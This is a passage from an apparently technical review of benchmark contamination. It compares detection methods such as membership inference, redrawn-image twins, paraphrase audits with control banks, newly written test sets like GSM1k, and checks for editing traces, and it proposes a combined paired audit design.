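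The same study tried to identify leaked items from the probabilities a model assigns to their text, which is known as membership inference. It measured success as the chance that a leaked sentence gets a higher score than an unleaked one, so guessing yields 0.5. On WinoGrande, four methods reached only 0.52–0.53 for sentences with one leaked copy and 0.66–0.69 for those with 16, but at least 0.98 for those with 64 or 256. The methods therefore barely detected light leaks, though these leaks also inflated benchmark scores very little.

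The models' memorisation was tied to the format of the text. The Hubble team leaked a different set of WinoGrande sentences into the training data as multiple-choice questions, with the blank left open and the two names listed as options. When tested on these sentences with the blank filled in, the models did worse than on unseen sentences, and their accuracy fell further as the number of leaked copies rose. The models may have memorised the text that follows the blank, and so recognised it whichever name was filled in. Changing a test's format can therefore cause a drop in accuracy that an auditor could mistake for a failed twin, even though the correct answer is the same.

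Training on the leaked sentences did not make the models better at WinoGrande in general. On sentences with zero copies, the perturbed models did slightly worse than the standard ones. In the knights and knaves experiment, models that memorised puzzles also got better at new ones. Wei and colleagues suggest that a handful of test items scattered through pretraining are too few to teach a task, whereas Xie and colleagues trained their models only on puzzles, using thousands of them in some runs.

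Unintended leakage in another benchmark, ELLie, shows that a leaked item can also help a model answer its partner. ELLie tests whether a model understands sentences with omitted words. The standard models got almost nothing right, while the perturbed models got more than half right, even on items with zero copies. The team then noticed that many ELLie items share a first sentence and differ only in the question that follows. Random assignment had put such items in different groups, so the models had often seen an item very similar to an "unseen" one. They may have learned the expected form of answer from the similar item, or something about the shared sentence. Either way, a paired test could have missed this leak, because accuracy rose on both members of the pair.

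### Redrawing a picture to change the answer

The road-sign example comes from an experiment with planted leaks in vision-language models. Park and colleagues call their method multi-modal semantic perturbation, and it has four steps:

1. A program picks one of the wrong options at random and makes it the new correct answer.
2. GPT-4o receives the picture, the question, the old answer and the new one, and writes a detailed description of a picture in which the new answer would be right.
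3. Software traces the edges in the original picture. An image generator, Flux with an add-on called ControlNet, draws a new picture that follows both the edges and the description, so the overall layout stays the same.
4. A person checks that the question has one clear answer for the new picture, and discards the item if it doesn't. Poor image quality alone is no reason to discard it.

The description has to take the old answer into account. When the researchers left that answer out, the generator more often omitted something the question depended on, and models that had not been trained on the test items did much worse on the redrawn images.

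They applied the method to RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, and to MMStar. The check kept 440 of the 765 RealWorldQA items and 495 of the 1,500 MMStar items. (The paper also gives 478 for MMStar, but its percentages fit 495.) Many items failed because the generator drew lettering and complicated shapes poorly, so the surviving set probably has too few questions that depend on them. Without deliberate training on test items, the LLaVA model scored 37.8% on the original versions of the surviving MMStar items and 32.9% on the full set, which suggests that the surviving items are also somewhat easier.

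The researchers created the leaks by fine-tuning two open models, LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on the original test items. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. The models went through the items one, two or three times. In some runs they adjusted all the weights, and in others they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. The table gives part of the MMStar results, in per cent.

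| Model | Training on test items | Originals | Redrawn | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | None | 37.8 | 69.3 | +31.5 |
| LLaVA | LoRA, one pass | 52.5 | 44.2 | −8.3 |
| LLaVA | LoRA, three passes | 54.3 | 38.2 | −16.2 |
| LLaVA | All weights, one pass | 41.8 | 33.3 | −8.5 |
| LLaVA | All weights, three passes | 50.7 | 37.0 | −13.7 |
| Qwen2-VL | None | 62.0 | 78.2 | +16.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | LoRA, one pass | 77.4 | 73.3 | −4.0 |
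| Qwen2-VL | LoRA, three passes | 91.5 | 67.5 | −24.1 |
| Qwen2-VL | All weights, one pass | 71.3 | 47.3 | −24.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | All weights, three passes | 96.8 | 44.0 | −52.7 |

The uncontaminated models did much better on the redrawn items, partly because the generator tends to make the important object larger and clearer. In one case, a traffic sign that was barely legible in the photograph fills much more of the new picture. The hard edits in *MATH-Perturb*, by contrast, made problems more difficult for all models. With the redrawn images, greater difficulty can't explain why the contaminated models did worse.

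### The rule for flagging a model

Park and colleagues flag a model as contaminated if its accuracy is lower on the redrawn items than on the originals. The rule needs no untouched copy of the model for comparison and no threshold other than zero. Across the two models, the two benchmarks and four ways of fine-tuning, it flagged all 48 contaminated versions and neither untouched model.

The evidence on false alarms is weaker. Besides the two untouched models, the researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Phi-3.5-Vision and InternVL-2.5-8B, and none of them did worse on the redrawn items. But the researchers had to assume that these four were clean, so the result can't confirm that the rule avoids flagging clean models.

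Some of the margins were also small. On RealWorldQA, the untouched Qwen2-VL model gained 0.9 points, which is four items out of 440. If a model gets exactly one version right in 30% of the pairs, the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points, so a clean model with equal ability on both versions would often show a drop by chance. Requiring a statistically significant drop would avoid most of these false alarms but miss the weakest leaks.

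On MMStar the bias is in the opposite direction, because the redrawn items are much easier than the originals. If a leak raised LLaVA's accuracy on the originals from 38% to 60% but left its accuracy on the redrawn items at 69%, the rule would not flag the model. The rule caught the contaminated versions because their accuracy on the redrawn items fell sharply as well as because their original scores were inflated.

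The rule also benefits from comparing two accuracies instead of using pair accuracy. In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned LLaVA on one photograph from each NaturalBench pair and tested it on the other. After three training passes that updated all its weights, the model got 98.6% right on the leaked photographs and 52.7% on their partners, so it must have solved at least 51.3% of the pairs. Before fine-tuning, it scored about 66% on each side, so its pair accuracy could have been anywhere from 32% to 66%. A larger version of the same model had solved only 38.6% of NaturalBench pairs. The leak may well have raised pair accuracy, since a model that has memorised one answer only has to get the other right. The 46-point gap between the two sides is much clearer evidence of the leak.

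### Other detectors on the same models

The researchers ran several existing detectors on the same contaminated models. CircularEval reorders the answer options and counts an item as correct only if the model is right in every order. "Choice confusion" makes each item easier by replacing the wrong options with correct answers to unrelated questions, and flags a model that doesn't improve. The blind baseline flags a model if its accuracy without the picture rises after fine-tuning. The table shows how many of six contaminated LLaVA models each method caught on each benchmark.

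| Method | MMStar | RealWorldQA | Needs an untouched copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawn images | 6 | 6 | No |
| CircularEval | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| Choice confusion | 0 | 5 | No |
| Blind baseline | 5 | 6 | Yes |

The blind baseline did nearly as well as the redrawn images, missing only one model, whose blind accuracy on MMStar fell from 19.4% to 8.7% after three passes. But an outside auditor could seldom make this comparison, because it requires a clean copy of the model, and nobody outside the company has one for a commercial model. Choice confusion would have caught all twelve cases if the auditor had a clean copy, since every contaminated version gained less from the easier options than the clean model did on both benchmarks. On MMStar, the untouched LLaVA gained 34.1 points, while the contaminated versions gained between 1.0 and 21.0.

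Three text-only methods did badly. One compares the probability of the test items in their published order with their probability in a shuffled order, and its results for LLaVA on RealWorldQA barely changed after the leak. Another hides the answer options and checks whether the model can reproduce them. On MMStar, LLaVA's success rate fell from 14.5% to about 3% after three passes, although it had just trained on those options. A model can evidently learn which answer goes with a picture without learning to reproduce the question.

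### Leaks in different words

A developer might leak reworded test items into training data, by accident or to hide them. To imitate this, Park and colleagues had GPT-4o write three paraphrases of each question and kept the one that shared the fewest five-word sequences with the original. They fine-tuned the models on these paraphrases with the original pictures, then tested them on the published questions and the redrawn items.

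The rule flagged all 48 of these models too. LLaVA's accuracy on the MMStar originals rose from 37.8% to as much as 62.4%, so training on leaked items still raised scores when the items were reworded. The weakest case was a Qwen2-VL model trained with LoRA for one pass through RealWorldQA, which scored 72.5% on the originals and 71.6% on the redrawn items. The difference is again four items, so this flag could easily be due to chance.

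Hubble got a different result with text alone. It trained two models on paraphrases of MMLU questions, and both still scored at chance on the originals, so there was no inflated score to detect. The pictures may explain the difference. Paraphrasing an MMLU question changes most of the model's input, whereas the vision-language models were given the same picture in training and in the test. They also trained on little else, while the Hubble paraphrases were a tiny part of a large training set.

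### Whether fine-tuning damaged the models

Fine-tuning on a small set of questions can make a model worse at other tasks. If that happened here, the contaminated models could have failed the redrawn items because they had become worse at reading pictures, not because they were recalling the old answers.

LLaVA's results after one training pass that updated all its weights suggest that damage to the model played a part. Its accuracy on the redrawn MMStar items was 36 points lower than the untouched model's. If repeating original answers had caused the whole drop, LLaVA would have memorized the answers to at least 36% of the items and gotten those originals right. But it scored only 41.8% on the originals, which leaves less than 6 points from the other 64% of items, an accuracy of about 9% on them. Guessing among four options would yield 25%, so something other than recalled answers must have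 caused part of the drop.

A run with a mixture of six benchmarks supports the same conclusion. After one pass of training all its weights, LLaVA scored 32.2% on the MMStar originals, lower than before this training, and 30.4% on the redrawn items. The rule flagged this model, and the items had leaked, but its score was not inflated. After a second pass, it scored 77.8% on the originals and 45.1% on the redrawn items. Accuracy on the redrawn items rose by almost 15 points between the passes, presumably because the model was recovering from the disruption of the first. If recall were the only thing lowering that accuracy, it should have fallen as the model memorised more.

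The choice confusion results help to separate the two causes, although the researchers didn't use them for this. In that test, the picture and the right answer stay the same as in training, so remembering the answer can't lower the score. After three LoRA passes, LLaVA scored 2.8 points below the untouched model on this test, at 69.1%, but 31.1 points below it on the redrawn items. Its general ability to answer picture questions had apparently survived, so most of the loss on the redrawn items came from the change of picture and answer. However, memory may have raised the choice confusion score and hidden some damage, and a test with the original pictures can't show whether the model became worse at handling unfamiliar ones.

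In the NaturalBench experiment, where both members of each pair are real photographs, accuracy on the partner photographs also fell, from 65.9% to between 52.7% and 57.3% after three training passes. The generator's style therefore can't be the only cause. A model that simply repeated its memorised answers would have got almost none of the partners right, because their answers are opposite. Scores slightly above 50% look more like those of a model that has lost part of its ability to judge new pictures and often guesses.

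Fine-tuning on leaked items can also improve a model on pictures it has not seen. The researchers asked LLaVA to describe pictures from CounterCurate, a set of near-identical pairs of generated images, and GPT-4o judged whether each description was closer to the right caption or to its partner's. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the leaked pictures from 72.2% to around 90%, and on their unseen partners from 76.9% to between 85.8% and 88.9%. The rule missed three of the 12 contaminated models because, after one pass of training, they scored slightly higher on the partners than on the leaked pictures.

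A direct test would compare each model with a copy fine-tuned for just as long on similar questions from outside the benchmark, which the study does not include. If that copy also failed the redrawn items, the cause would be damage. Another option would be to leak a random half of the benchmark and compare results on the redrawn versions of both halves, as Hubble's design allows for text. It would also help to know how often a contaminated model's wrong answer to a redrawn item was the correct answer to the original, but Park and colleagues do not report this.

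### Leaks closer to ordinary training

Fine-tuning on a benchmark is an unusually strong form of leak. The model is trained on every item in a short time at the end of its training, and the Hubble results suggest that models memorize text most strongly when they encounter it late. Test items that entered a commercial model's training data from the web would usually be a far smaller share of that data, and the model might have encountered them long before training ended.

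The models were also small. LLaVA and Qwen2-VL have about seven billion parameters, and Hubble's largest models have eight billion. Park and colleagues repeated the RealWorldQA experiment with a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA and found a clear gap, with scores of 57–77% on the originals and 33–45% on the redrawn items. Training on test items may be easier to detect in larger models, since Hubble's larger models tended to memorise more from the same number of copies, but neither experiment included a model close in size to the leading ones.

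In the experiment closest to ordinary training, the researchers mixed RealWorldQA into the 665,000 examples that teach LLaVA to follow instructions, and trained the model on all of them once. This contaminated model scored 51.8% on the original items and 50.0% on the redrawn ones, while the uncontaminated model scored 52.1% and 56.4%. The rule flagged the contaminated model on a difference of eight items out of 440, which is within the range of chance, and training on the test items had not raised its benchmark score.

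## Reworded questions that keep the answer, and what they miss

Auditors of public benchmarks reword questions more often than they write twins, because a reworded question needs no new answer. In one problem from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the model must work out how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. In a reworded version, Maria might send a three-page report to each of two clients twice a week, which leaves the answer at 624. If a model solves the published problem but not the reworded one, the auditor suspects that it relied on memorized wording.

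*SPENCE* (2026) runs a typical audit of this kind on models that turn ordinary questions into database queries. It ranks paraphrases of each question by how much their grammar differs from the original's. Accuracy dropped considerably on the paraphrases that differed most, which the paper takes as a possible sign of contamination. It treats unchanged accuracy as "no contamination / robust generalization", but accuracy would also stay the same if a model had memorised the questions well enough to recognise them when reworded.

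### Splitting the gap into exposure and form mismatch

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, designed an audit that needs only a right-or-wrong score for each answer, and then tested how much contamination it would miss. Each published question has two reworded forms with the same numbers, facts and answer. For each question they calculate

*D* = *Y*₀ − (*Y*₁ + *Y*₂)/2

where *Y*₀ is 1 if the model gets the published form right and 0 if not, and *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ do the same for the reworded forms. A model that solves the problem about James and only one of its two reworded forms has *D* = 1 − ½ = ½. The average of *D* over all the audited questions is the observed gap, Δ.

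A positive gap can have two causes. The model may have seen the published wording in training, or the new wording may simply be harder for it. Opoku and Banahene therefore write

Δ = τ + *b*

where τ is the part due to exposure and *b* is the form mismatch, meaning the gap that the same model would show if it had never seen the questions. An auditor can measure Δ but not *b*.

To estimate *b*, they wrote a control bank of questions that had never been public, each with its own reworded forms. No model can have memorised these questions, so any gap on them comes from the rewording. The form mismatch may still differ between the control bank and the benchmark, so the auditor has to state the largest plausible difference, which the paper calls the transport radius, ρ.

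Suppose the observed gap is 6 points, the gap on the control bank is 4, and the radius is 2. The form mismatch on the benchmark is then between 2 and 6 points, so exposure accounts for between 0 and 4 points. Sampling error widens this range. If the observed gap could be from 3 to 9 points and the control gap from −1 to 9, the exposure effect could be anywhere from 3 − 9 − 2 = −8 to 9 + 1 + 2 = 12 points.

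Opoku and Banahene used a radius of 2 points for their main results and also reported other values up to 10. The choice is a judgement, and 2 points may be too low. People wrote the benchmark questions and a language model reworded them, but a language model drafted both versions of the control questions. The radius has to cover any effect of that difference.

### The audit of five open models

The audit covered 200 questions from GSM8K and 200 from the science test ARC. The models were Qwen2.5 in two sizes, Phi-3-mini, SmolLM2-1.7B and OLMo-2-7B, ranging from 1.5 to about 7 billion parameters. For GSM8K, the rewording changed the names and sentences. For ARC, it changed the question but left the four options unchanged.

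Opoku and Banahene decided in advance to report an advantage from exposure only if both the interval for the observed gap and the wider interval for τ excluded zero. None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark met this rule. The observed gaps ranged from −2.5 to +4.5 points, and all ten of their intervals included zero. The first GSM8K run cut off many long answers, but a second run with a higher length limit gave the same result, even though Qwen2.5-7B's score on the published questions rose from 71% to 93%.

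Rewording can change the results on individual questions even when the average gap is near zero, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. SmolLM2's average gap on GSM8K was 4.5 points, but 83 of its 200 questions had a gap in one direction or the other. In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) make the same point about methods that try to suppress memorised answers. If a method leaves half the scores too high and the other half too low by the same amount, the average looks right even though every score is wrong.

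The rule for claiming exposure was also very insensitive. In simulations, Opoku and Banahene gave models an artificial advantage of ten points on the published wording. The interval for the observed gap excluded zero in 96% of GSM8K audits and 100% of ARC audits, but the full rule flagged only 5% and 11% of them. With a 20-point advantage, it flagged 58% and 64%. The rule missed these advantages mainly because the control banks had only 60 arithmetic and 40 science questions, which made the estimates of form mismatch imprecise. It falsely flagged exposure in at most 0.4% of simulated audits with no advantage.

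### Leaking the questions on purpose

Even a very precise estimate of the gap would miss any benefit that a leak brings to both the published and reworded forms. To measure that benefit, Opoku and Banahene fine-tuned four small models on 1,000 texts that included the published wording of 100 of the audited GSM8K problems. They used the other 100 audited problems as controls and kept all reworded forms out of the training data.

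The controls were necessary because fine-tuning made the models worse at arithmetic in general. In the first run with Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy rose from 46% to 61% on the leaked problems and fell from 49% to 40% on the unleaked ones, so the leak added 15 + 9 = 24 points. On reworded forms, accuracy rose by 8.5 points for the leaked problems and fell by 9 for the unleaked ones, so the leak added 17.5 points. An audit that compares published and reworded forms would detect only the 6.5-point difference between these two effects.

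The table gives the effect of the leak in percentage points, averaged over four training runs per model. The last column is the effect on unseen paraphrases divided by the effect on the leaked wording.

| Model | Leaked wording | Unseen paraphrases | Visible gap | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +24.3 | +15.4 | +8.9 | 63% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | +12.5 | +4.0 | +8.5 | 32% |
| OLMo-2-1B | +46.0 | +36.1 | +9.9 | 78% |
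| StableLM-2-1.6B | +18.0 | +21.3 | −3.3 | 118% |
| Average effect | +25.2 | +19.2 | +6.0 | 76% |

On average, a paraphrase audit missed an estimated 76% of the leak's effect, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%. A share above 100% means the leak raised accuracy more on unseen paraphrases than on the wording in the training data. This happened with StableLM, where the gap had the wrong sign even though the leak had raised accuracy on the leaked problems by 18 points.

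These figures change how the earlier audit should be read. If only a quarter of a leak's effect shows up in the gap, a ten-point gap implies that the leak raised scores on the published questions by about 40 points. Even then, the full rule would rarely flag the model.

The 76% is a rough figure from an unusual setting. The models were tiny by current standards, and they trained on the leaked problems three times in a short final stage. OLMo's effect is large partly because leaking protected problems from a loss of accuracy. In one run, its accuracy on the unleaked problems fell by 34 points. Without OLMo, the average share is 74%, but the other three models range from 32% to 118%.

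Other experiments suggest that the share that carries over depends heavily on the material and the training. Nothing carried over when Wei and colleagues trained *Hubble* models on paraphrased MMLU questions. But in a multiple-choice test of personal details from invented biographies, the eight-billion-parameter model trained on the original biographies was right 100% of the time, and the one trained on paraphrases was still right 89% of the time.

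### A leak that the audit could not detect at all

The ARC audit had a more basic weakness. The researchers scored a model by comparing the probabilities it gave to the text of each option, but their first attempt at a leak used training texts that ended with the letter of the right answer, such as "Answer: A". Accuracy on the leaked questions fell by 18 points because the model had learned to favour whichever option came first.

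They then ran a corrected version, although their plan had ruled out further ARC experiments. Each training text now gave the question followed by the words of the right option. StableLM's accuracy rose from 46% to 100% on the leaked questions and from 42% to 98% on their reworded forms. Relative to the unleaked questions, the gain was 49 points on the published wording and 51 on the new wording, so the audit would have shown a gap of −2 points. The reworded forms kept the options word for word, so a model that remembered the right option could still find it in the list.

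Opoku and Banahene also had a language model write and check versions with new wording for both the question and the options. Across four training runs, the leak still raised accuracy on these versions by about 20 points. When they repeated the training without any leaked questions, the corresponding effect was close to zero. No person had read the reworded versions, so some may contain errors, but these would bias the result only if they affected the leaked and unleaked questions differently.

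### What a twin should expose

If a question is reworded but its answer stays the same, a model can still answer correctly from memory. A model that has learned the problem about James may recognise the three pages, two friends and two letters a week under other names and answer 624, which is still right. It may also remember the steps of the solution, which work equally well for Maria's reports.

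If James writes four-page letters instead, the answer becomes 832, and a model that repeats 624 is wrong. Suppose a leak had the average benefit shown in the table, and all of it came from remembered answers. Accuracy would rise by 25 points on the leaked problems but would not rise on their twins, so the gap between them would widen by 25 points instead of six. It could widen further if the model gave remembered answers to twins it could otherwise have solved. Wrong answers that match the original problem's answer, here 624, would be further evidence of memory.

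A twin won't reveal everything a model gained from a leak. If training taught the model to multiply a weekly figure by 52, it will solve the four-page version too. A more general improvement in arithmetic would raise accuracy on originals, reworded forms, twins and unrelated problems. Xie and colleagues' puzzle-trained models improved in this way while also memorising their training puzzles. Such skill is real but may be narrow. *Soft Contamination*, a study of training data that resembles test items, found that the gains from such data typically did not extend to related benchmarks.

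There seem to be only partial comparisons of the two methods on a single model trained on leaked questions. Xie and colleagues came closest. They tested their fine-tuned models on both kinds of edit, and changing the logic usually revealed more memorisation than changing the wording, as one would expect if remembered answers survive rewording. But their rewordings were mild, and they used generated puzzles instead of a public benchmark. Park and colleagues showed that twins can detect image models trained on paraphrased questions, but didn't test those models on fresh paraphrases.

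In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) leaked five benchmarks to ten models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, then tried 20 ways of updating the questions. Sixteen kept the meaning, for example by substituting synonyms, adding typing errors or translating the text. The other four had a language model write new questions on the same material, which changed far more than a minimal pair does.

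The study measured "resistance", the share of updated questions on which a model's result, right or wrong, was the same before and after the leak. None of the 16 rewording methods had significantly higher resistance than the unmodified questions on all five benchmarks. On ARC, after heavy contamination, resistance was 87.0% for the unmodified questions, 90.2% with synonyms, and between 94.1% and 97.6% for the newly written questions. Resistance also falls when a model gets a question wrong that it had answered correctly before the leak, so it doesn't isolate memorization.

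The effect of translation varied widely between benchmarks. Translating the questions into Chinese raised resistance from 59.7% to 95.9% on RepliQA, which asks about invented people and places, but only from 73.7% to 75.0% on GSM8K. Memorizing the exact text may help little after translation, but the numbers in an arithmetic problem stay the same in any language.

### When the new wording is harder

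Form mismatch can cause the opposite mistake, making a clean model look contaminated. Opoku and Banahene report that Xiao and Cheng (2026) reanalysed answers that Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) had released with *ConStat*, a contamination detector. On HellaSwag, clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases than on the originals. An auditor who took this gap as evidence of memorisation would wrongly flag models that had never seen the test.

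Xiao and Cheng corrected for this by subtracting the gap of a clean base model. The corrected gap was 18.7 points for models trained on the test questions and −1.2 for models trained only on the benchmark's ordinary training questions, so paraphrases can reveal a strong leak. But it was −9.1 for models trained on paraphrases of the test questions, so the method would miss a leak of reworded questions. It also requires a clean copy of the model.

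The mismatch can depend on how the auditor reads a model's answers. On the private science questions in *CleanScore*, SmolLM2 scored 8.8 points lower on the public-style wording than on the reworded forms when the researchers compared option probabilities, but 8.8 points higher when they asked it for a letter. Memory can't explain either result because the questions were private, but chance may explain part of the reversal because there were only 40 questions.

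Opoku and Banahene also simulated audits of clean models with a form mismatch of this size, using a test that ignores the control bank. The test gave a statistically significant result in 69% of the audits, and in 11% when the mismatch was only two points.

Rewording can also change a question's meaning. Sun and colleagues tested a question about the age at which people can vote, and an automatic rewording set it in the United States, which made the original answer wrong. The heavier rewordings that protected most against leaks also changed clean models' results the most. A rewording that combined six kinds of edit changed whether a clean model answered correctly for 31% of MMLU questions.

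*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* shows that paraphrase audits are hard to interpret without controls. It tested six models on 100 MMLU questions in three forms: the original, a paraphrase, and an "indirect" version that describes the main subject instead of naming it. Average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. The paper attributes the drops to reliance on familiar wording. But a question that describes a person or a law without naming it takes an extra step to answer, so a model that doesn't rely on familiar wording could lose accuracy too.

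GPT-4o wrote all the new versions and was also one of the models tested. Its score rose from 58.8% on the originals to 67.7% on the paraphrases, while the scores of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B fell by more than 13 points. GPT-4o may do better on questions it phrased itself. The averages by subject and by model also conflict, although they should agree because the subjects had nearly equal numbers of questions. Averaged by subject, accuracy on the originals is 66.0%, which makes the drop to the indirect versions 11.5 points instead of 7.0.

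The study's largest drops, of 19.8 points, were in law and ethics, which it argues are also areas where many questions appear online. The match is loose because, for law, the paper cites the share of questions found online for professional subjects in general and for accounting. Some of the drops may also come from the ordinary sensitivity to wording that *Same Question, Different Answers* reports.

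### GSM1k, a newly written match for GSM8K

Another option is to write a new test in the same style. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems to match GSM8K, without help from language models. The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing its answer, and the team discarded any problem where the solver's answer differed from the original. The team also matched the sizes of the answers to those in GSM8K, since large numbers are harder for models.

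The resulting test, GSM1k, has no pairs, so the comparison with GSM8K depends on how well the two sets match overall. When Zhang and colleagues hid one new problem among four from GSM8K, people picked it out 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set was probably no harder. Two older language models, trained only on data from before GSM8K came out in 2021, also scored about the same on both.

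Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems in GSM1k, with consistent drops in the Phi and Mistral families. The leading models of mid-2024 showed little or no drop. Because every answer is new, a model gains no advantage from remembering GSM8K answers, even if it can still recall them when the questions are reworded. GSM1k can therefore reveal memorisation that a paraphrase audit would miss. But a model trained on thousands of problems in the style of GSM8K will probably do better on both sets, and the more closely the two sets match, the less of that benefit the comparison can show.

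Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the models with the largest drops gave the highest probability to the text of GSM8K, and found a rank correlation of only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops, a version of Mistral trained with feedback on its reasoning steps, gave the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models gave it a high probability and had a few GSM8K problems in their public training data, but they had almost no drop. The researchers conclude that leaked questions probably don't fully explain the drops. Developers may also have trained on similar problems, or released whichever version of a model did best on GSM8K.

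A model could also score lower on the new problems and still be able to do arithmetic. Phi-2, a small model, lost 6% but still solved more than half of them, about as many as Llama-2-70B, which is over 25 times its size.

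## Building a paired audit of a public benchmark

An auditor can cover what paraphrase audits and newly written tests miss by combining twins, reworded forms and control pairs. Researchers have mostly tested these parts separately, so there is evidence for each step of a combined audit but little for the whole audit. *MATH-Perturb* includes twins but no never-public controls. Opoku and Banahene did write such controls, but without twins.

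### Sampling and writing the items

The auditor first draws original items at random from the whole benchmark and decides how to analyse the results before testing any model. Choosing items that look easy to edit would limit the result to an unusual subset. Some items will still drop out because they have no valid twin, as Park and colleagues found when they redrew pictures. The auditor should report how many items dropped out, and whether the model did better or worse on them than on the originals that were kept.

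Each remaining original gets a twin and a reworded form. The auditor also writes new originals in the style of the benchmark, keeps them private, and edits them by the same rules to make control pairs. The main result compares two drops in accuracy:

excess drop = (published originals − published twins) − (control originals − control twins)

Subtracting the control drop removes the effects of harder questions and tempting wrong answers, to the extent that the two sets match. Memorization of the published answers affects only the first bracket.

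To keep the sets matched, the same people should write both sets of edits, make the same kinds of change in the same proportions and, if possible, not know which originals are public. They should also keep the edits small and write them without using the tested models, as Gardner and colleagues advised. The twin of a multiple-choice question should keep the original answer among its options.

### Having people check the answers

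Sometimes an edit doesn't change the correct answer. A model that reads the twin properly will then give the original answer, and the audit will count this as a sign of memorization. Every twin therefore needs to be checked, and language models can do this in place of people at a lower cost.

*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, November 2026) tested this substitute on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. It used 348 English pairs from BLiMP, each judged by about 20 people, and 1,693 pairs from BLiMP's Quebec French counterpart, QFrBLiMP, each judged by 12. For 19 of the English pairs and 112 of the French pairs, at most half the judges preferred the sentence the benchmark labels correct.

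Three language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, then chose the better sentence in each pair. On the English pairs, they agreed with the human majority 94–95% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people. But they caught only 9–20% of the pairs whose labels people had rejected, while a single person caught 47%. Most labels are right, so a checker that almost always accepts the label will usually agree with the majority and still miss the bad labels. The gap was smaller in French, where the models caught 38–46% and a single person caught 50%.

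The models also rejected many good pairs, and these were unusually hard for other models. For their main filter, Tang and Qu had Gemini 3.8 Flash rate each sentence separately and flagged a pair if the intended sentence didn't get the higher rating. Among the pairs whose labels people supported, ten small open models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on the flagged pairs than on the others. Removing every flagged pair raised the models' scores by 5.6 points more than removing the same number at random.

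In one French pair, 11 of the 12 judges preferred "matériaux" to "médiums" as the word for a painter's materials. Every automatic check flagged the pair, and only two of the ten tested models preferred "matériaux". Deleting the pair would have hidden a real difference between the models and French speakers.

Pairs that people flagged were also hard for models, so removing them raises scores too. On the French set, all ten models scored higher after automatic filtering than after human filtering, by 3.4 points on average. There was no such difference in English or in a Dutch replication, though in Dutch the automatic filter still raised scores by 1.6 points more than random removal did.

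These figures come from grammar tests and small models, so they may not apply to twins of ordinary questions, but the same risk probably does. If a checking model shares the tested model's prior, it will tend to reject a twin when that prior favours the original answer, and the audit will lose its most useful items. It is safer to have at least three people answer each twin without seeing the answer key. A language model can suggest which twins need a closer look, but people should decide which to remove.

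### Looking for traces of editing

A correct twin may still be recognisable as an edited text. Awkward wording could lower a model's accuracy, or it could hide memorisation by signalling that the familiar answer no longer applies.

Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCheck*, measured how much such traces can distort a test. They studied systems that judge whether a set of passages contains enough evidence to answer a question. Suppose the question is where a film's director was born. One passage names the director as Anna Berg, and another gives Anna Berg's birthplace. The test needs three versions:

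- The original, in which both passages name Anna Berg.
- A broken version, in which the second passage gives the birthplace of Clara Holm instead, so the two facts no longer connect.
- An edited but intact version, in which both passages name Clara Holm.

The usual test compares only the original with the broken version, so a system can pass either by following the link between the passages or by noticing that someone has edited the text. The third version distinguishes these two cases because it has been edited but still contains the evidence.

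For any two versions, let AUC be the share of cases in which the system gives the first a higher score than the second, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. Han and colleagues define two paired contrasts:

chain effect = AUC(intact edit above broken) − 0.5

edit effect = AUC(original above intact edit) − 0.5

A system that follows only the evidence should have a large chain effect and an edit effect near zero. The table shows results for four of the systems on 2,276 pairs from HotpotQA, a test whose questions need two passages to answer. The last column is the chain effect minus the size of the edit effect.

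| System | Original above broken | Chain effect | Edit effect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on one layer of Qwen3.8-27B | 0.995 | 0.192 | 0.432 | −0.240 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, asked directly | 0.969 | 0.321 | 0.303 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3-32B, asked directly | 0.913 | 0.292 | 0.167 | 0.126 |
| Gemma-4-31B, asked directly | 0.859 | 0.322 | 0.046 | 0.276 |

The classifier has the best score on the usual test but is affected most by the editing. Gemma has the lowest of the four usual scores and is affected least. On 2,214 of the pairs, the researchers also tried a scorer that uses only the probability a language model assigns to each passage by itself, and it reached 0.997.

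The intact version has two edited passages and the broken version has one, which puts systems that react to editing at a disadvantage. When the researchers edited a second passage in the broken version, the classifier's difference rose from −0.240 to −0.019. Most of its apparent preference for editing traces therefore depended on the unequal number of edits.

They also built a stricter control with two replacement names, so that each edited passage appeared equally often in intact and broken sets. A system that scores passages one at a time gets exactly 0 on this control, and the maximum is 0.5. All 11 systems scored between 0.308 and 0.484, so they responded to whether the names matched. But a program that only compares the two names scores 0.5, so a high score doesn't show that a system can reason across passages.

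In an audit of a public benchmark, the reworded form can serve as the edited version with an unchanged answer. It should be edited about as much as the twin. The auditor can also check whether a program can tell edited items from originals by their text. A simple program may not be enough. In another dataset, a program that used word overlap and length reached only 0.568 on this kind of edit, although the edits could be detected almost perfectly from a language model's probabilities on HotpotQA.

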